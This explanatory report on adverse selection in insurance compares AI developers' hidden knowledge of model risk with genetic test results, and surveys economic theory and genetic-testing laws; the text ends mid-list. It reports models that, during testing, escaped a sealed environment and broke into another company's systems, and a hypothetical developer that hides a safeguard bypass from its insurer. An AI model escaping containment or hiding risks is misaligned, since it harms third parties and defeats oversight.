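# Adverse selection when AI developers know more about model risk than insurers or regulators

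## What is adverse selection, and why compare AI developers with people who take genetic tests?

Adverse selection is the tendency of people or firms who privately know they are high risks to buy more insurance at a given price, which raises the insurer's costs. It requires private information, which is knowledge of a risk that one party to a contract has and the other lacks. Economists worked out the basic theory in the 1970s and began applying it to genetic tests in the 1990s. Many governments have since restricted how insurers may use the results of those tests. Companies that build advanced AI models are now in a partly similar position. They test their own models, and their insurers and regulators see only some of the results.

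Suppose a forty-year-old woman's father had Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disorder. She had a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and a test available since 1993 shows that she did. Symptoms usually start between 30 and 50, and most patients eventually spend years in a nursing home, so she applies for long-term care insurance, which pays for help at home or in an institution. For *Genetic Adverse Selection* (2009), Oster, Shoulson and colleagues reviewed a number of American application forms for this insurance. The forms had a question about whether the applicant had ever been diagnosed with Huntington's, but none about genetic risk or a parent's illness. She can answer everything truthfully and will probably pay the same as any healthy person her age. She can expect to get back almost four dollars for each dollar of premium, compared with about 82 cents for an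 average buyer.

People in her position do seem more likely to buy insurance. About 10% of the general population in the study owned long-term care insurance, compared with 25% of people with Huntington's in the family and close to 50% of those who had tested and knew they were carriers. That last figure comes from a small group. Only 91 participants took the test during the study, and the researchers had to infer the results and could do so for only 67. But carriers were also 30 percentage points more likely to own the insurance than people who had tested negative for the mutation. Chance decides which child inherits it, so differences in wealth or caution are unlikely to explain the gap.

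Now suppose that a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, tests a model its customers already use and finds that a persistent user can get past the safeguards and have the model break into other people's computers. The developer has not published this finding. Its liability policy runs out next month, and the renewal form covers revenue, customer numbers and security certificates, but not test results. The developer renews at last year's price and asks for a higher coverage limit.

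This second case is invented, but developers do get worrying test results. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI ran internal evaluations of a coming model and could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI announced that result itself, so insurers could have read about it. Other information comes out through journalists rather than company announcements. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report what staff at the two companies thought of models nobody outside could use. Neither article indicates how many comparable results remain undisclosed.

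### Premiums, risk classes and the two ways cover goes wrong

The premium is the price a policyholder pays up front. It has to cover the insurer's expected claims, running costs and profit, so the insurer needs to estimate how likely each applicant is to claim. Underwriting means making that estimate and then deciding whether to accept the applicant and at what price. Applicants whom the insurer cannot or is not allowed to tell apart form a risk class, and everyone in the class pays the same premium.

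*Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024) gives the example of a 35-year-old man who buys a policy that pays $100,000 if he develops prostate cancer by 65. Using only non-genetic facts, the insurer puts him in the standard class, where every man's estimated risk is between about 4.1% and 6.8%, a range narrow enough for a single price. The men then learn their polygenic indexes, scores that predict disease risk by adding up the small effects of very many genetic variants. With the scores available today, the man at the 20th percentile of the class has a risk of 2.1% and the man at the 80th has a risk of 7.7%. Ignoring interest and overheads, the policy is worth about $2,100 to the first and $7,700 to the second. An insurer that may not look at the scores charges both men the class average, roughly $5,200.

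The first man has a reason to leave, and the second has a reason to stay or buy a bigger policy. If enough men act on their scores, the insurer's remaining customers will be riskier on average than it priced for. It then raises the premium, and the next-lowest risks may leave too. How far this goes depends on how much more than the fair price people will pay for coverage, and on how many of them know their score. Azevedo and colleagues assume in this example that everybody does. That is far from true today, although tens of millions of people have bought a home genetic test of some kind.

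Liability insurance works on the same principle but pays for harm the policyholder does to others, usually including the cost of defending the lawsuit. It also raises a second serious problem, moral hazard, which is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The Huntington's carrier cannot change her genetic risk by being careless, so her case is close to pure adverse selection, but a developer with generous cover could test less or release sooner. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this danger grows mainly with the policy limit. He says insurers respond by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, monitoring its behavior, requiring safety standards and refusing claims that follow gross negligence.

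Adverse selection and the carelessness that insurance can encourage are easy to define, but they are hard to tell apart in claims records. If the developers with the most cover also caused the most damage, the more dangerous developers might have bought more cover, or having cover might have made developers careless. An insurer would want to know which, because inspecting applicants before the sale helps mostly with selection, while a large deductible helps mostly with carelessness.

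In the AI case, an insurer would inspect model evaluations. These are tests of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do, including tests of its safeguards. Some are standard question sets that allow comparison between models. Others test the model on the job it will be used for. In red teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave, which gives some idea of how bad the worst case could be.

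Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think the risk of adverse selection is high by default for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. They give the example of two automated voice services that offer financial advice to callers and look alike from outside. One has strong filters on what it may say and proper human oversight, and the other has neither. The business running each service, called a deployer because it uses a model that someone else may have built, knows which kind it has. As evidence that such differences are large, they cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The results varied dramatically even though the models were of similar ability and age.

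So there is plenty of hidden variation in risk, which makes adverse selection possible. But the copyright experiment did not test whether riskier firms actually buy more cover. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover and would gain if insurers took this kind of testing seriously.

### The insurer's problem and the regulator's

Strictly speaking, adverse selection is a problem only for insurers, though private information is a problem for regulators too. An insurer has to consider whom it attracts at a given price, because it can turn applicants away and low-risk customers can leave if they feel overcharged. A regulator's rules bind careful and reckless developers alike, and a careful developer cannot opt out without leaving the country. Regulation therefore has no direct counterpart to the spiral in which prices rise and low-risk customers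 leave.

The regulator has to decide which developers to believe and how strictly to treat them. If a developer reports that its tests found nothing serious, the model may be safe, but the tests may have been weak or the developer may have left something out. The regulator will be lenient with dangerous firms if it believes every such report. But if it believes none, it will subject careful firms to checks designed for dangerous ones, and the careful firms will see little point in being candid next time.

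Regulators and insurers also have different tools. Lawmakers can give a regulator the power to demand answers and punish false ones. An insurer can refuse to sell coverage, or it can reward openness with lower premiums. Trout and colleagues recommend meaningfully lower premiums for applicants who give testers deeper access.

### What the genetic case has in common with AI

In both cases, the private knowledge comes from a test that the person or firm can choose not to take. Oster and colleagues cite an estimate that only 5–10% of people at risk of Huntington's have had the predictive test. There is no cure, and many fear living with a bad result. AI developers have different motives, but they too can choose which evaluations to run, how hard to push the model, and when to stop. A person or developer who hasn't tested has no result to hide from an insurer.

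Many lawmakers have barred insurers from asking for genetic test results or from using them. Insurers normally spend money to fill gaps in what they know, so a rule that deliberately keeps such a gap is unusual, and it lets economists study the effects.

No law bars an insurer from asking a developer about its evaluations. Trout and colleagues put test logs from before a model's release on the list of things a thorough underwriter would ask about. If underwriters do not get them, the reasons lie elsewhere. Secrecy is one. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to a vetted group of partners, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re objected that most independent evaluators could not get at it. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," runs the complaint in Global Reinsurance, a trade publication. (The UK's AI Security Institute did test Mythos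 and published what it found, so outsiders were not completely in the dark.)

Cost is another reason. Careful underwriting of AI still takes more skilled manual work than many policies could pay for. Insurers also lack expertise and data. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market in London. The surveyors acknowledged that most answers rested on opinion, because insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI. That survey was about ordinary businesses, but Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, suspects that the gap could stay especially wide for AI developers because the technology changes so quickly.

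The Huntington's study is closer to this situation than the bans are, because the forms in the study just left the question out. Lawmakers can, at least in principle, close an information gap caused by a ban by lifting the ban. AI insurers are already allowed to ask, but that has not helped them much.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a Huntington's carrier, who cannot change their genome, a developer can respond to a bad test result by changing its model, and an insurer can reward it for doing so. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, for example, describes finding ways around the model's safeguards, fixing them, and then rerunning old attacks to check that the fixes hold. But because models change, test results go out of date, and a clean evaluation in January may be weak evidence about the model on sale in June.

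The number of possible customers is also very different. Millions of people buy personal insurance, so an insurer can get the average right without knowing much about any one of them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and three of them supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on, according to the figure Trout and colleagues use. An insurer can hardly rely on an average across so few customers, and repeating the Huntington's study on them wouldn't give a statistically meaningful answer.

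Unlike one policyholder's Huntington's disease, which does not spread to others, a fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders in the same week. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) lists claims from a shared model update as a separate failure of the insurance contract, alongside adverse selection. Even an insurer that knew everything the developer knows might refuse to cover losses that arrive all at once, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of adverse selection.

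Long-term care insurance pays for the buyer's own care, whereas the victims of an AI failure are often strangers to the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability with their safeguards switched off when the models escaped the sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI at the time. When the victims are outsiders, it is less certain that the riskiest developers will buy the most cover. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might do. Such a firm would go bankrupt before paying the full bill for a disaster, so it has little reason of its own to insure against one, however risky its models are.

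The same incident shows that developers' knowledge is limited. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week after it happened. A positive Huntington's test predicts disease almost with certainty in anyone who lives long enough. An evaluation that "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability predicts claims much less reliably, and sometimes the developer will know no more than the insurer. The uncertainty may then make the premium very high, but it does not cause adverse selection.

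Finally, the two cases differ in fairness. Many people think it wrong to charge someone more for insurance, or refuse to cover them, because of genes they didn't choose, and they may accept some adverse selection to avoid doing so. That objection doesn't apply to a company that chose to build and sell an AI model. The company may have good reasons to keep a test result from the public, for instance because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but it could still show the result to an underwriter bound to confidentiality.

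## When does private knowledge of risk break an insurance market?

Private knowledge of risk can shrink an insurance market slightly or stop sales altogether. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic explanation of the worst case. In its example, sellers of used cars know how good their cars are and buyers don't, so all cars have to sell at one price. Owners of the best cars keep them rather than accept that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale. Buyers then offer less, and owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

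In Akerlof's numerical example, no cars sell. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should sell. But at any price P, only owners whose cars are worth P or less to them will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore P/2, which is worth 0.75P to a buyer. No buyer will pay P for that, and a lower price doesn't help, because the average quality falls with it.

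In insurance the customer has the private knowledge, and the price rises instead of falling. Akerlof's example was medical insurance for Americans over 65. As the premium rises, the people who still buy are increasingly certain that they will need it. He cited a 1956 survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65. This fits his argument but doesn't prove it, because the most common kind of insurance was group insurance, which usually came with a job, so retirement could also explain the gap.

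### A market with a $100 million loss

Suppose many firms each face a possible loss of $100 million. Each knows its own yearly probability of the loss, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 10%. The insurer knows the range but not any individual firm's probability. It has no running costs and only wants to break even. Each firm will pay up to 1.3 times its own expected loss, because it prefers a steady premium to the risk of one huge loss. A firm with a 4% risk, for example, loses $4 million a year on average and will pay up to $5.2 million for full cover.

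The average risk is 5%, so the insurer starts with a premium of $5 million. Only firms with a risk of at least 3.85% find that worth paying (5 divided by 1.3 is 3.85). The others leave, which raises the average risk to 6.92%, so the insurer has to charge more.

| Premium | Firms that stay | What the insurer now needs to charge |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00m | above 3.85% | $6.92m |
| $6.92m | above 5.33% | $7.66m |
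| $7.66m | above 5.89% | $7.95m |
| ... | ... | ... |
| $8.125m | above 6.25% | $8.125m |

The process stops when the least risky firm still insured is just willing to pay the average cost of covering all the insured firms. If that firm's risk is c per cent, then 1.3c = (c + 10)/2, which gives c = 6.25. The premium is $8.125 million, and 62.5% of the firms have no insurance. Economists call this market unravelling, whether the market only shrinks, as it does here, or disappears. The firm with the 4% risk would still pay $5.2 million for cover that costs $4 million to provide, but no insurer can sell it that policy without also attracting riskier firms.

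If firms will pay no more than their expected loss, the equation becomes c = (c + 10)/2, and the only solution is c = 10. Every firm leaves except any whose risk is exactly 10%.

A 30% margin can sustain part of this market, although a 50% margin could not sustain Akerlof's car market, because the two markets differ at the bad end of the range. Akerlof's worst car is worth nothing, so however far the price falls, the average car on offer is worth only half as much as the best one. Here the worst firm has a 10% risk, so as the safer firms leave, the remaining firms become more alike, until the safest of them is willing to pay a premium based on the group's average risk.

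The riskiest firms benefit, because a firm with a 10% risk pays $8.125 million for cover that would cost it $10 million if the insurer knew its risk. Durnin, Hoy and Ruse (2012), in *Genetic Testing and Insurance*, make the same point about laws that keep test results from insurers. A single price for everyone usually falls between the fair prices for low and high risks. They therefore reject an American actuaries' association's claim to Congress that such laws would raise the cost of insurance for everyone.

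### When insurers offer a choice of policies

So far the insurer has sold only full cover at one price. Real insurers offer policies with different deductibles and limits, and a customer's choice among them can reveal something about its risk. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, worked out what happens when competing insurers use that information.

Suppose there are only two kinds of firm. Safe firms have a 2% chance of losing $100 million, and risky firms have an 8% chance. As before, a firm values cover at 1.3 times the payout it expects. (Rothschild and Stiglitz described risk aversion more generally, but the logic is the same.) If insurers could tell the firms apart, full cover would cost a safe firm $2 million and a risky one $8 million. Since they can't, every risky firm will ask for the $2 million policy.

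An insurer can prevent this by limiting the cover in the cheap policy. It offers a choice between full cover for $8 million and $28 million of cover for $560,000, which is the fair price for a safe firm. A risky firm chooses full cover, which is worth $10.4 million to it and so leaves it $2.4 million better off, compared with about $2.35 million under the small policy. A safe firm chooses the small policy, because full cover is worth only $2.6 million to it. The insurer can therefore tell which firms are risky from the policies they choose.

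Only the safe firms lose from this arrangement. They would buy full cover at the fair price, but they have to go without 72% of it to show that they are safe. The risky firms gain nothing, since they pay the same $8 million they would pay if the safe firms didn't exist. Rothschild and Stiglitz observed that if high-risk customers admitted their risk, others would be better off and nobody would be worse off.

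An insurer might instead try selling full cover to everyone at the average price. Suppose only 5% of the firms are risky. The average risk is then 2.3%, and safe firms would rather pay $2.3 million for full cover than buy the small policy. But a rival can offer $90 million of cover for $1.9 million. The safe firms switch because saving $400,000 matters more to them than losing $10 million of cover. The risky firms keep their full cover. The rival makes $100,000 on each customer, and the first insurer loses $5.7 million on each risky firm.

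So neither arrangement is stable when risky firms are rare. An insurer can draw everyone away from the menu by offering a shared policy, and a rival can then draw the safe firms away from that policy. Rothschild and Stiglitz concluded that a competitive insurance market may have no equilibrium, meaning that whatever policies are on offer, a competitor could gain by offering something else. With these numbers, that happens when fewer than about 7% of the firms are risky.

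How seriously to take this depends on how insurers expect their rivals to react. In an alternative theory by the economist Charles Wilson, an insurer expects competitors to withdraw policies that lose money. In the example, withdrawing the shared policy would push the risky firms onto the $90 million policy as well, and it would lose money too. An insurer that foresaw this wouldn't launch it, so the shared policy could survive. Rothschild and Stiglitz thought such foresight more plausible in a market with few sellers than in a competitive one. More recently, *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information*, by Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko, showed that an equilibrium always exists if insurers and customers can both choose what information to disclose.

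As Durnin and colleagues explain, the menu also requires each customer to buy from a single insurer. Otherwise a risky firm could buy small policies from several insurers and cover its whole $100 million loss for about $2 million. Many insurers prevent this by paying only for losses that no other policy covers.

### Hendren's test for whether any trade survives

*Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (Hendren, 2013) starts from the fact that insurers often reject applicants instead of quoting them a higher price. From 2007 to 2009, America's four largest individual health insurers rejected about one in seven applications. Most people whom insurers reject are far from certain to claim, so there should be some price at which both sides gain. For example, fewer than 25% of people ineligible for long-term care insurance enter a nursing home within five years.

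His explanation is that people with a known health problem often know more about their risk than the insurer does. The insurer can see from medical records that an applicant has had a stroke, but only she knows whether her children will look after her or how hard she will work at physical therapy. Both affect her chance of ending up in a nursing home.

Hendren's test begins with one person's probability of loss, p. If a policy appeals to her, it will also appeal to everyone in her risk class with a higher probability. To insure her, an insurer must therefore charge enough to cover the average risk of everyone at p or above. Trade is possible if at least one person in the class would pay that price for even a small amount of cover. Hendren proved that if nobody would, no policy or menu of policies can make money. This goes further than Akerlof, who considered a single good of uncertain quality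 at a single price.

The implicit tax measures how hard this condition is to meet. It is how much more than the fair price for its own risk a buyer must pay to share a policy with everyone riskier. If p is the buyer's own probability of loss and a is the average probability among everyone with a risk of p or higher, then:

implicit tax = [a / (1 − a)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)] − 1

The formula uses odds instead of plain probabilities because, in Hendren's set-up, the buyer pays the premium only if the loss doesn't happen. For the marginal firm in the $100 million example, p is 0.0625 and a is 0.08125. The odds are 0.0667 and 0.0884, so the implicit tax is 32.7%. (Dividing the premium of $8.125 million by the firm's expected loss of $6.25 million gives a markup of exactly 30%. The small difference comes from using odds.)

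To estimate the tax in real markets, Hendren used a survey that asked older Americans to estimate their chances of events such as going into a nursing home, and then tracked what happened to them. He used insurers' underwriting guidelines to identify which of these people insurers would refuse. He then estimated how much people knew about their own risk beyond what an insurer would use to set a price. The table shows the lowest implicit tax in each group, excluding the riskiest 20% because there are too few of them to estimate it well.

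| Type of insurance | People insurers refuse | People insurers serve |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term care | 83% | 16% |
| Disability | 66% | 7% |
| Life | 43% | 35% |

The lowest tax is therefore 7 to 35% in working markets and 43 to 83% in the segments insurers refuse to serve. Later researchers, including Azevedo and colleagues in their work on genetic scores, use these ranges as a benchmark. But the gap between the ranges is less certain than it appears, because none of the figures for people insurers serve is statistically distinguishable from zero, and in life insurance the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

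The tax also has to exceed what people would pay. The evidence is best for long-term care, where earlier research suggests that most 65-year-olds would not accept a markup above 60%. For disability insurance, estimates of the markup people would accept range from 46% to 109%, so a tax of 66% might or might not stop trade. Hendren's other evidence from long-term care is that insurers refuse everybody over 80, which is about the age when he found that healthy people start to have private information.

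In the $100 million example, the comparable figure is the tax on a firm with an 8% risk, because 80% of the firms are safer than that. The tax is 13.7%, well within the range for working markets, even though most of the firms are uninsured. A low figure on this measure therefore means only that insurers can sell to some firms.

### Looking for adverse selection in claims records

Hendren's method needs people's own estimates of their risk, which are rarely available. Most researchers instead use data on cover and claims. If selection is adverse, customers with more cover should claim more than others in the same risk class. *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Cohen and Siegelman, 2010) reviews studies of this prediction for car, life, health, crop and long-term care insurance. Researchers confirmed it in some markets but not in others, and sometimes for only some policies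 within a market.

Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié developed a widely used version of the test. It uses everything the insurer knew about each customer to predict, in two separate equations, how much cover the customer buys and the customer's accidents. If people who buy more cover than predicted also have more accidents than predicted, something the insurer didn't know probably links the two. Chiappori and Salanié found no significant link among French drivers. *Asymmetric information in insurance*, by Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, reports a positive correlation in French data using a more general version of the test.

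The test is easy to get wrong. Suppose an insurer charges young drivers more and the researcher doesn't know the drivers' ages. If young drivers also buy more cover, the researcher will find a correlation that has nothing to do with private information. Deductibles can also distort the result. A driver with a $1,000 deductible won't report a $400 dent, but a driver with a $200 deductible will, so the second driver makes more claims even if both are equally careful. Cohen dealt with this in her study of car insurance by counting only accidents costly enough for both kinds of customer to report. Even a correctly measured correlation could come from moral hazard rather than adverse selection.

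The correlation can be missing even when private information is present. In *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, Finkelstein and McGarry (2006) found two kinds of people buying long-term care insurance. Some knew they were likely to need care. Others just liked being insured, and they needed less care than insurers expected. The two groups' effects on average risk roughly cancelled out, so people with more insurance were no riskier overall. An earlier version, *Private Information and its Effect on Market Equilibrium*, described the second group as cautious people, who are more likely to have insurance and less likely to enter a nursing home.

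Hendren instead argues that researchers find no adverse selection among policyholders because underwriters have already kept out the people who would cause it. In his data, only the people whom insurers would refuse could predict their own nursing home use better than an insurer could. If he is right, claims records may show no adverse selection even in a market where private information does a lot of damage, because the people it harms never become customers.

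Caution can also reverse the usual pattern, so that safer customers are more likely to buy insurance. Economists call this advantageous selection. *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets* (de Meza and Webb, 2001) describes a market where people who don't mind risk take few precautions and have little interest in insurance. Cautious customers are safer and keep the premium low, and the low premium draws in the reckless ones. The market can then end up with too much insurance, and a tax on insurance can leave everybody better off.

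A tax on insurance can leave both careful and careless firms better off. Suppose half the firms in a market are careful and half are careless. A careful firm costs $3 million a year to insure, including $1 million of paperwork, and is so cautious that it would pay up to $5.5 million. A careless firm costs $5.5 million to insure, with the same paperwork, but would pay only $5 million. If the premium equals the average cost of $4.25 million, both kinds buy, even though covering a careless firm costs more than the cover is worth to it. Now the government adds a tax of $2.1 million per policy. The careless firms drop out, so the premium falls to $3 million, or $5.1 million with the tax. If the government shares the revenue equally among all firms, each receives $1.05 million. A careful firm then pays a net $4.05 million, less than the original $4.25 million. A careless firm no longer has insurance,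 but the $1.05 million it receives is more than the $750,000 difference between what the policy was worth to it and what it paid.

An AI developer that worries a lot about lawsuits might both test its models more thoroughly and buy more insurance. So the developers with the highest coverage limits don't necessarily have the most dangerous models.

Price changes can also show which kind of selection is at work. Einav and Finkelstein (2011) use a graphical framework to examine how an insurer's average cost changes when its premium changes. Selection is adverse if a higher premium drives away safer customers and the average claim rises, and advantageous if it drives away riskier customers and the average claim falls. Because the policy stays the same, a change in claims is more likely to come from who is buying than from how careless insurance makes them.

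### When the insurer predicts better than the buyer

Everything so far assumes that customers can predict their own losses better than the insurer can. An insurer with records on millions of people may be the better predictor. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) analyzes a market in which each side knows something that the other doesn't. A customer knows whether his habits are disciplined or indulgent, but neither side knows whether he is especially vulnerable to disease. The insurer knows from its data how often indulgent habits and vulnerability to disease go together, and the customer doesn't.

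The customer therefore can't tell how much his habits matter. Indulgent people are the high risks if they tend to be vulnerable, but disciplined people may be the high risks if vulnerability is common enough among them. Somewhere in between, both groups have the same expected loss, so knowing one's habits doesn't help predict it. This is the best case for the insurer, because it can sell everyone full cover at the same price without worrying about who accepts. If it has no competitors, it can charge customers all that the cover is worth to them.

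The insurer would like customers to believe they are always in this situation, but its policies can reveal when they aren't. A menu tailored to the data separates high risks from low risks well, but a clever customer can work out from it what the data show. Brunnermeier and colleagues found that the insurer does best by combining two strategies. Over a range of possible correlations, it offers a single policy, so that customers can't learn the true correlation and have no use for what they know about themselves. Outside that range, it reveals what it knows and offers a menu, as in Rothschild and Stiglitz. Its profits are much higher if customers don't draw conclusions from the policies it offers.

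The analysis mostly considers a single insurer without competitors. Adding ordinary insurers without the special data to the analysis benefited both customers and the market as a whole. Forcing the insurer to publish its statistics also helped customers, but the insurer lost more in profit than customers gained.

Something similar could happen with AI. A business that uses an AI agent knows what its staff let the agent do. An insurer with claims from a thousand such businesses may know better which of those uses lead to losses. The business would then have private information but be unable to use it to estimate its own risk accurately.

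### Which conditions matter most

People often blame adverse selection without checking for it. In the mid-1980s, premiums for some kinds of American liability insurance rose sharply, and insurers stopped selling other kinds. The legal scholar George Priest argued in 1987 that courts had set off a spiral of adverse selection by making businesses liable for more and more harm. Other scholars criticized his account. Cohen and Siegelman cite the episode and advise policymakers to study the particular market or, failing that, to check whether it has the features that have caused trouble elsewhere, rather than rely on the general possibility of adverse selection.

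One such feature is private information that greatly improves on the loss predictions the insurer can already make. That improvement matters more than the information's total predictive power. Azevedo and colleagues expect little adverse selection from the well-known breast cancer mutations, partly because family history or medical records can reveal them. In the $100 million example, suppose the insurer inspects the firms and can put those with risks between 4% and 6% in a separate class. The premium for that class is $5 million and the safest firm in it will pay up to $5.2 million, so nobody leaves, even though the firms still know more about their risks than the insurer does.

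The share of customers who know their own risk also matters. Suppose only half of the firms in the original example know theirs, while the rest assume they are average and will pay up to $6.5 million. The premium then settles at about $5.8 million. Informed firms with risks below about 4.5% leave, but 78% of all firms stay insured, compared with 37.5% when every firm knows its risk. If no firm knows its own risk, neither side can predict the loss, and all firms buy at $5 million.

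Private knowledge of risk can break an insurance market only if customers also act on it. Durnin and colleagues cite an estimate that someone with a 50% higher risk of death buys only about 8 to 14.5% more life insurance. A firm that renews the same policy every year regardless of its test results affects the premium no more than a firm that runs no tests.

Finally, a market is less likely to break down when customers value cover highly. If the firms in the example were willing to pay 1.5 times their expected loss, half of them would stay insured, compared with only about 17% at 1.1 times. Insurers' running costs reduce the gap between what firms will pay and what it costs to cover them. If firms will pay 1.3 times their expected loss, as in the original example, and running costs equal 20% of claims, the premium rises to about $11.1 million and only one firm in seven stays insured.

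## How have lawmakers restricted insurers' use of genetic tests?

A genetic-information ban is a law or code that stops insurers from asking for or using genetic test results. British insurers accepted one in 2001, and the United States, Canada and Australia have since written their own. The bans differ in which tests and kinds of insurance they cover. Most still let insurers ask about illness in the applicant's family, which can reveal a good deal about inherited risk.

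Economists usually sort the possible rules into four types:

- **Free use:** the insurer may ask for past results and may also demand a new test.
- **Duty to disclose:** the insurer may not demand a new test, but applicants must hand over results they already have.
- **Consent:** the insurer may use only results that the applicant volunteers.
- **Full ban:** the insurer must ignore even volunteered results.

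Suppose three sisters apply for life insurance, and their father had Huntington's disease. One has tested positive, one has tested negative and one has never taken the test. Under free use, the insurer can test the third sister and price all three on their results. Under a duty to disclose, the insurer learns the two tested sisters' results but has to judge the third by her father's illness. Under a consent rule, the sister who tested negative can show her result and pay a normal price, while the sister who tested positive can withhold hers. Under a full ban, the insurer treats all three alike. If it may still ask about their father, the sister who tested negative pays more even though she will not get the disease.

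### Britain's agreement with its insurers

In 2000 a British government committee approved insurers' use of the Huntington's test for life insurance. A year later the government and the Association of British Insurers (ABI) agreed on a moratorium that ruled out most other uses of predictive tests. They renewed it several times, then replaced it in October 2018 with an open-ended agreement, the UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2018).

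An insurer that follows the code may demand the result of a predictive genetic test only if the policy is above a limit and the government has approved that test. The limits are £500,000 for life insurance, £300,000 for critical illness insurance, which pays out on diagnosis of a serious disease, and £30,000 a year for income protection. The test for Huntington's disease is still the only one approved, and only for life insurance. Someone who has tested positive for Huntington's can therefore buy £500,000 of life cover without disclosing the result. The limit applies to a person's total cover, so buying several smaller policies doesn't avoid it.

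Insurers must also ignore results from research studies, relatives' results, and tests taken after the cover began. They may use a volunteered result if it helps the applicant, for example by ruling out a disease that runs in the family.

The code restricts insurers' use of only predictive tests, which are tests on people without symptoms. Insurers may use diagnostic tests, which confirm or rule out a disease that symptoms suggest. They may also get a report from the family doctor if the applicant consents, and they may ask about relatives' illnesses. The child of a Huntington's patient may therefore be charged a high price or refused cover without ever having taken a test.

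The line between the two kinds of test isn't always clear. A test that finds an inherited mutation in a woman with breast cancer helps explain her cancer, but it also predicts a higher risk of ovarian cancer. The government asked for views on these definitions in 2023 and received 57 responses. More than 70% of respondents thought they would struggle to classify some tests, according to the government's latest review, also titled *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026). The government plans to have a group of experts re-examine the definitions.

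The code isn't legally binding and carries no fines. Insurers have to follow it to belong to the ABI, and most insurers outside the ABI have signed up too. A customer who thinks an insurer has broken it can complain to the company. If the customer already has a policy, the free Financial Ombudsman Service can take up the case.

Insurers can ask the UK government to approve more tests. They would have to show that the test is accurate, that people with the gene variant are very likely to become ill, and that premiums would rise noticeably if customers knew their results and insurers did not. At least four independent experts would then review the request. The government has not received a request in over 20 years.

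One reason may be that the limits cover almost everybody. In 2024, 93% of new life insurance policies were below £500,000. But the life insurance limit hasn't changed since 2001, while prices have risen by more than 80%, so it protects much less cover in real terms.

### North American laws

The United States began with health insurance. Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) in 2008, 13 years after the first version of the bill. Health insurers may not demand genetic tests or use genetic information to refuse applicants or set their premiums. The law also restricts employers. GINA counts family history as genetic information, so it is stricter on this point than the British code. It doesn't protect people who are already ill, though the Affordable Care Act later stopped health insurers from charging them more. Health plans that break GINA's rules can face a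 penalty of $100 a day for each person affected, an amount the government has since raised with inflation.

GINA doesn't apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, and most states let these insurers use genetic results. According to Prince (2025), at least nine states require "actuarial justification", which means a life insurer may use genetic information only if data on claims or deaths support doing so.

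Canada went further in 2017 with its Genetic Non-Discrimination Act, which bars anyone from requiring a person to take a genetic test or disclose past results as a condition of a contract or service. The act applies to all insurers and many other businesses but exempts doctors and medical researchers. It applies regardless of the amount of cover, and unlike the British code it also protects diagnostic test results. Insurers may use a result with the person's written consent, and they can still ask about diagnosed illnesses and family history. The maximum penalty is a fine of C$1 million and five years in prison.

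The act began as a senator's private bill, and members of the governing party voted for it even though their justice minister opposed it on constitutional grounds. Canada's provinces regulate insurance contracts, but the federal Parliament passed the act under its power to make criminal law. Quebec's government asked the province's Court of Appeal whether the act was constitutional, and the court struck down the main provisions in 2018.

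Canada's Supreme Court restored the restrictions by five votes to four in July 2020. Three of the majority judges held that Parliament could use the criminal law to protect people's control over their genetic information. The other two stressed the health risk of people avoiding useful tests. The four dissenters thought Parliament was really regulating contracts, especially insurance contracts. If they had won, the provinces would have had to write their own rules.

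That same month, Florida became the first US state to ban life insurers from using genetic test results, and the ban also covers disability and long-term care insurance. According to the Florida Institute for Pediatric Rare Diseases' *Protecting Genetic Information in Insurance* (2026), insurers may not request results or use them to decide on cover or premiums. The law applies whatever the amount of cover and, unlike the British code, makes no exception for favourable results that applicants volunteer. Insurers may still ask about family history and consider a diagnosis in the applicant's medical record, even if a doctor used a genetic test to make it. The state's insurance regulator enforces the law through its general powers.

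### Why Australia replaced its industry code

Australia took more than twenty years to reach a ban on life insurers' use of genetic test results. The debate was about life insurance, which in Australia includes disability and income cover, because the country's health insurers don't price by individual risk. In 2003 the Law Reform Commission recommended safeguards on insurers' use of genetic information, but life insurers remained free to use test results. A parliamentary committee recommended a ban in 2018. *Study protocol*, the plan for a research project on the Australian rules, reports that the committee thought protecting consumers from having to disclose results mattered more than any concern about adverse selection.

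The government didn't respond, but the industry did. Insurers' trade body, the Financial Services Council, brought in its own moratorium in July 2019. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, insurers could still ask for test results if total cover was above these amounts:

- A$500,000 for death or total permanent disability
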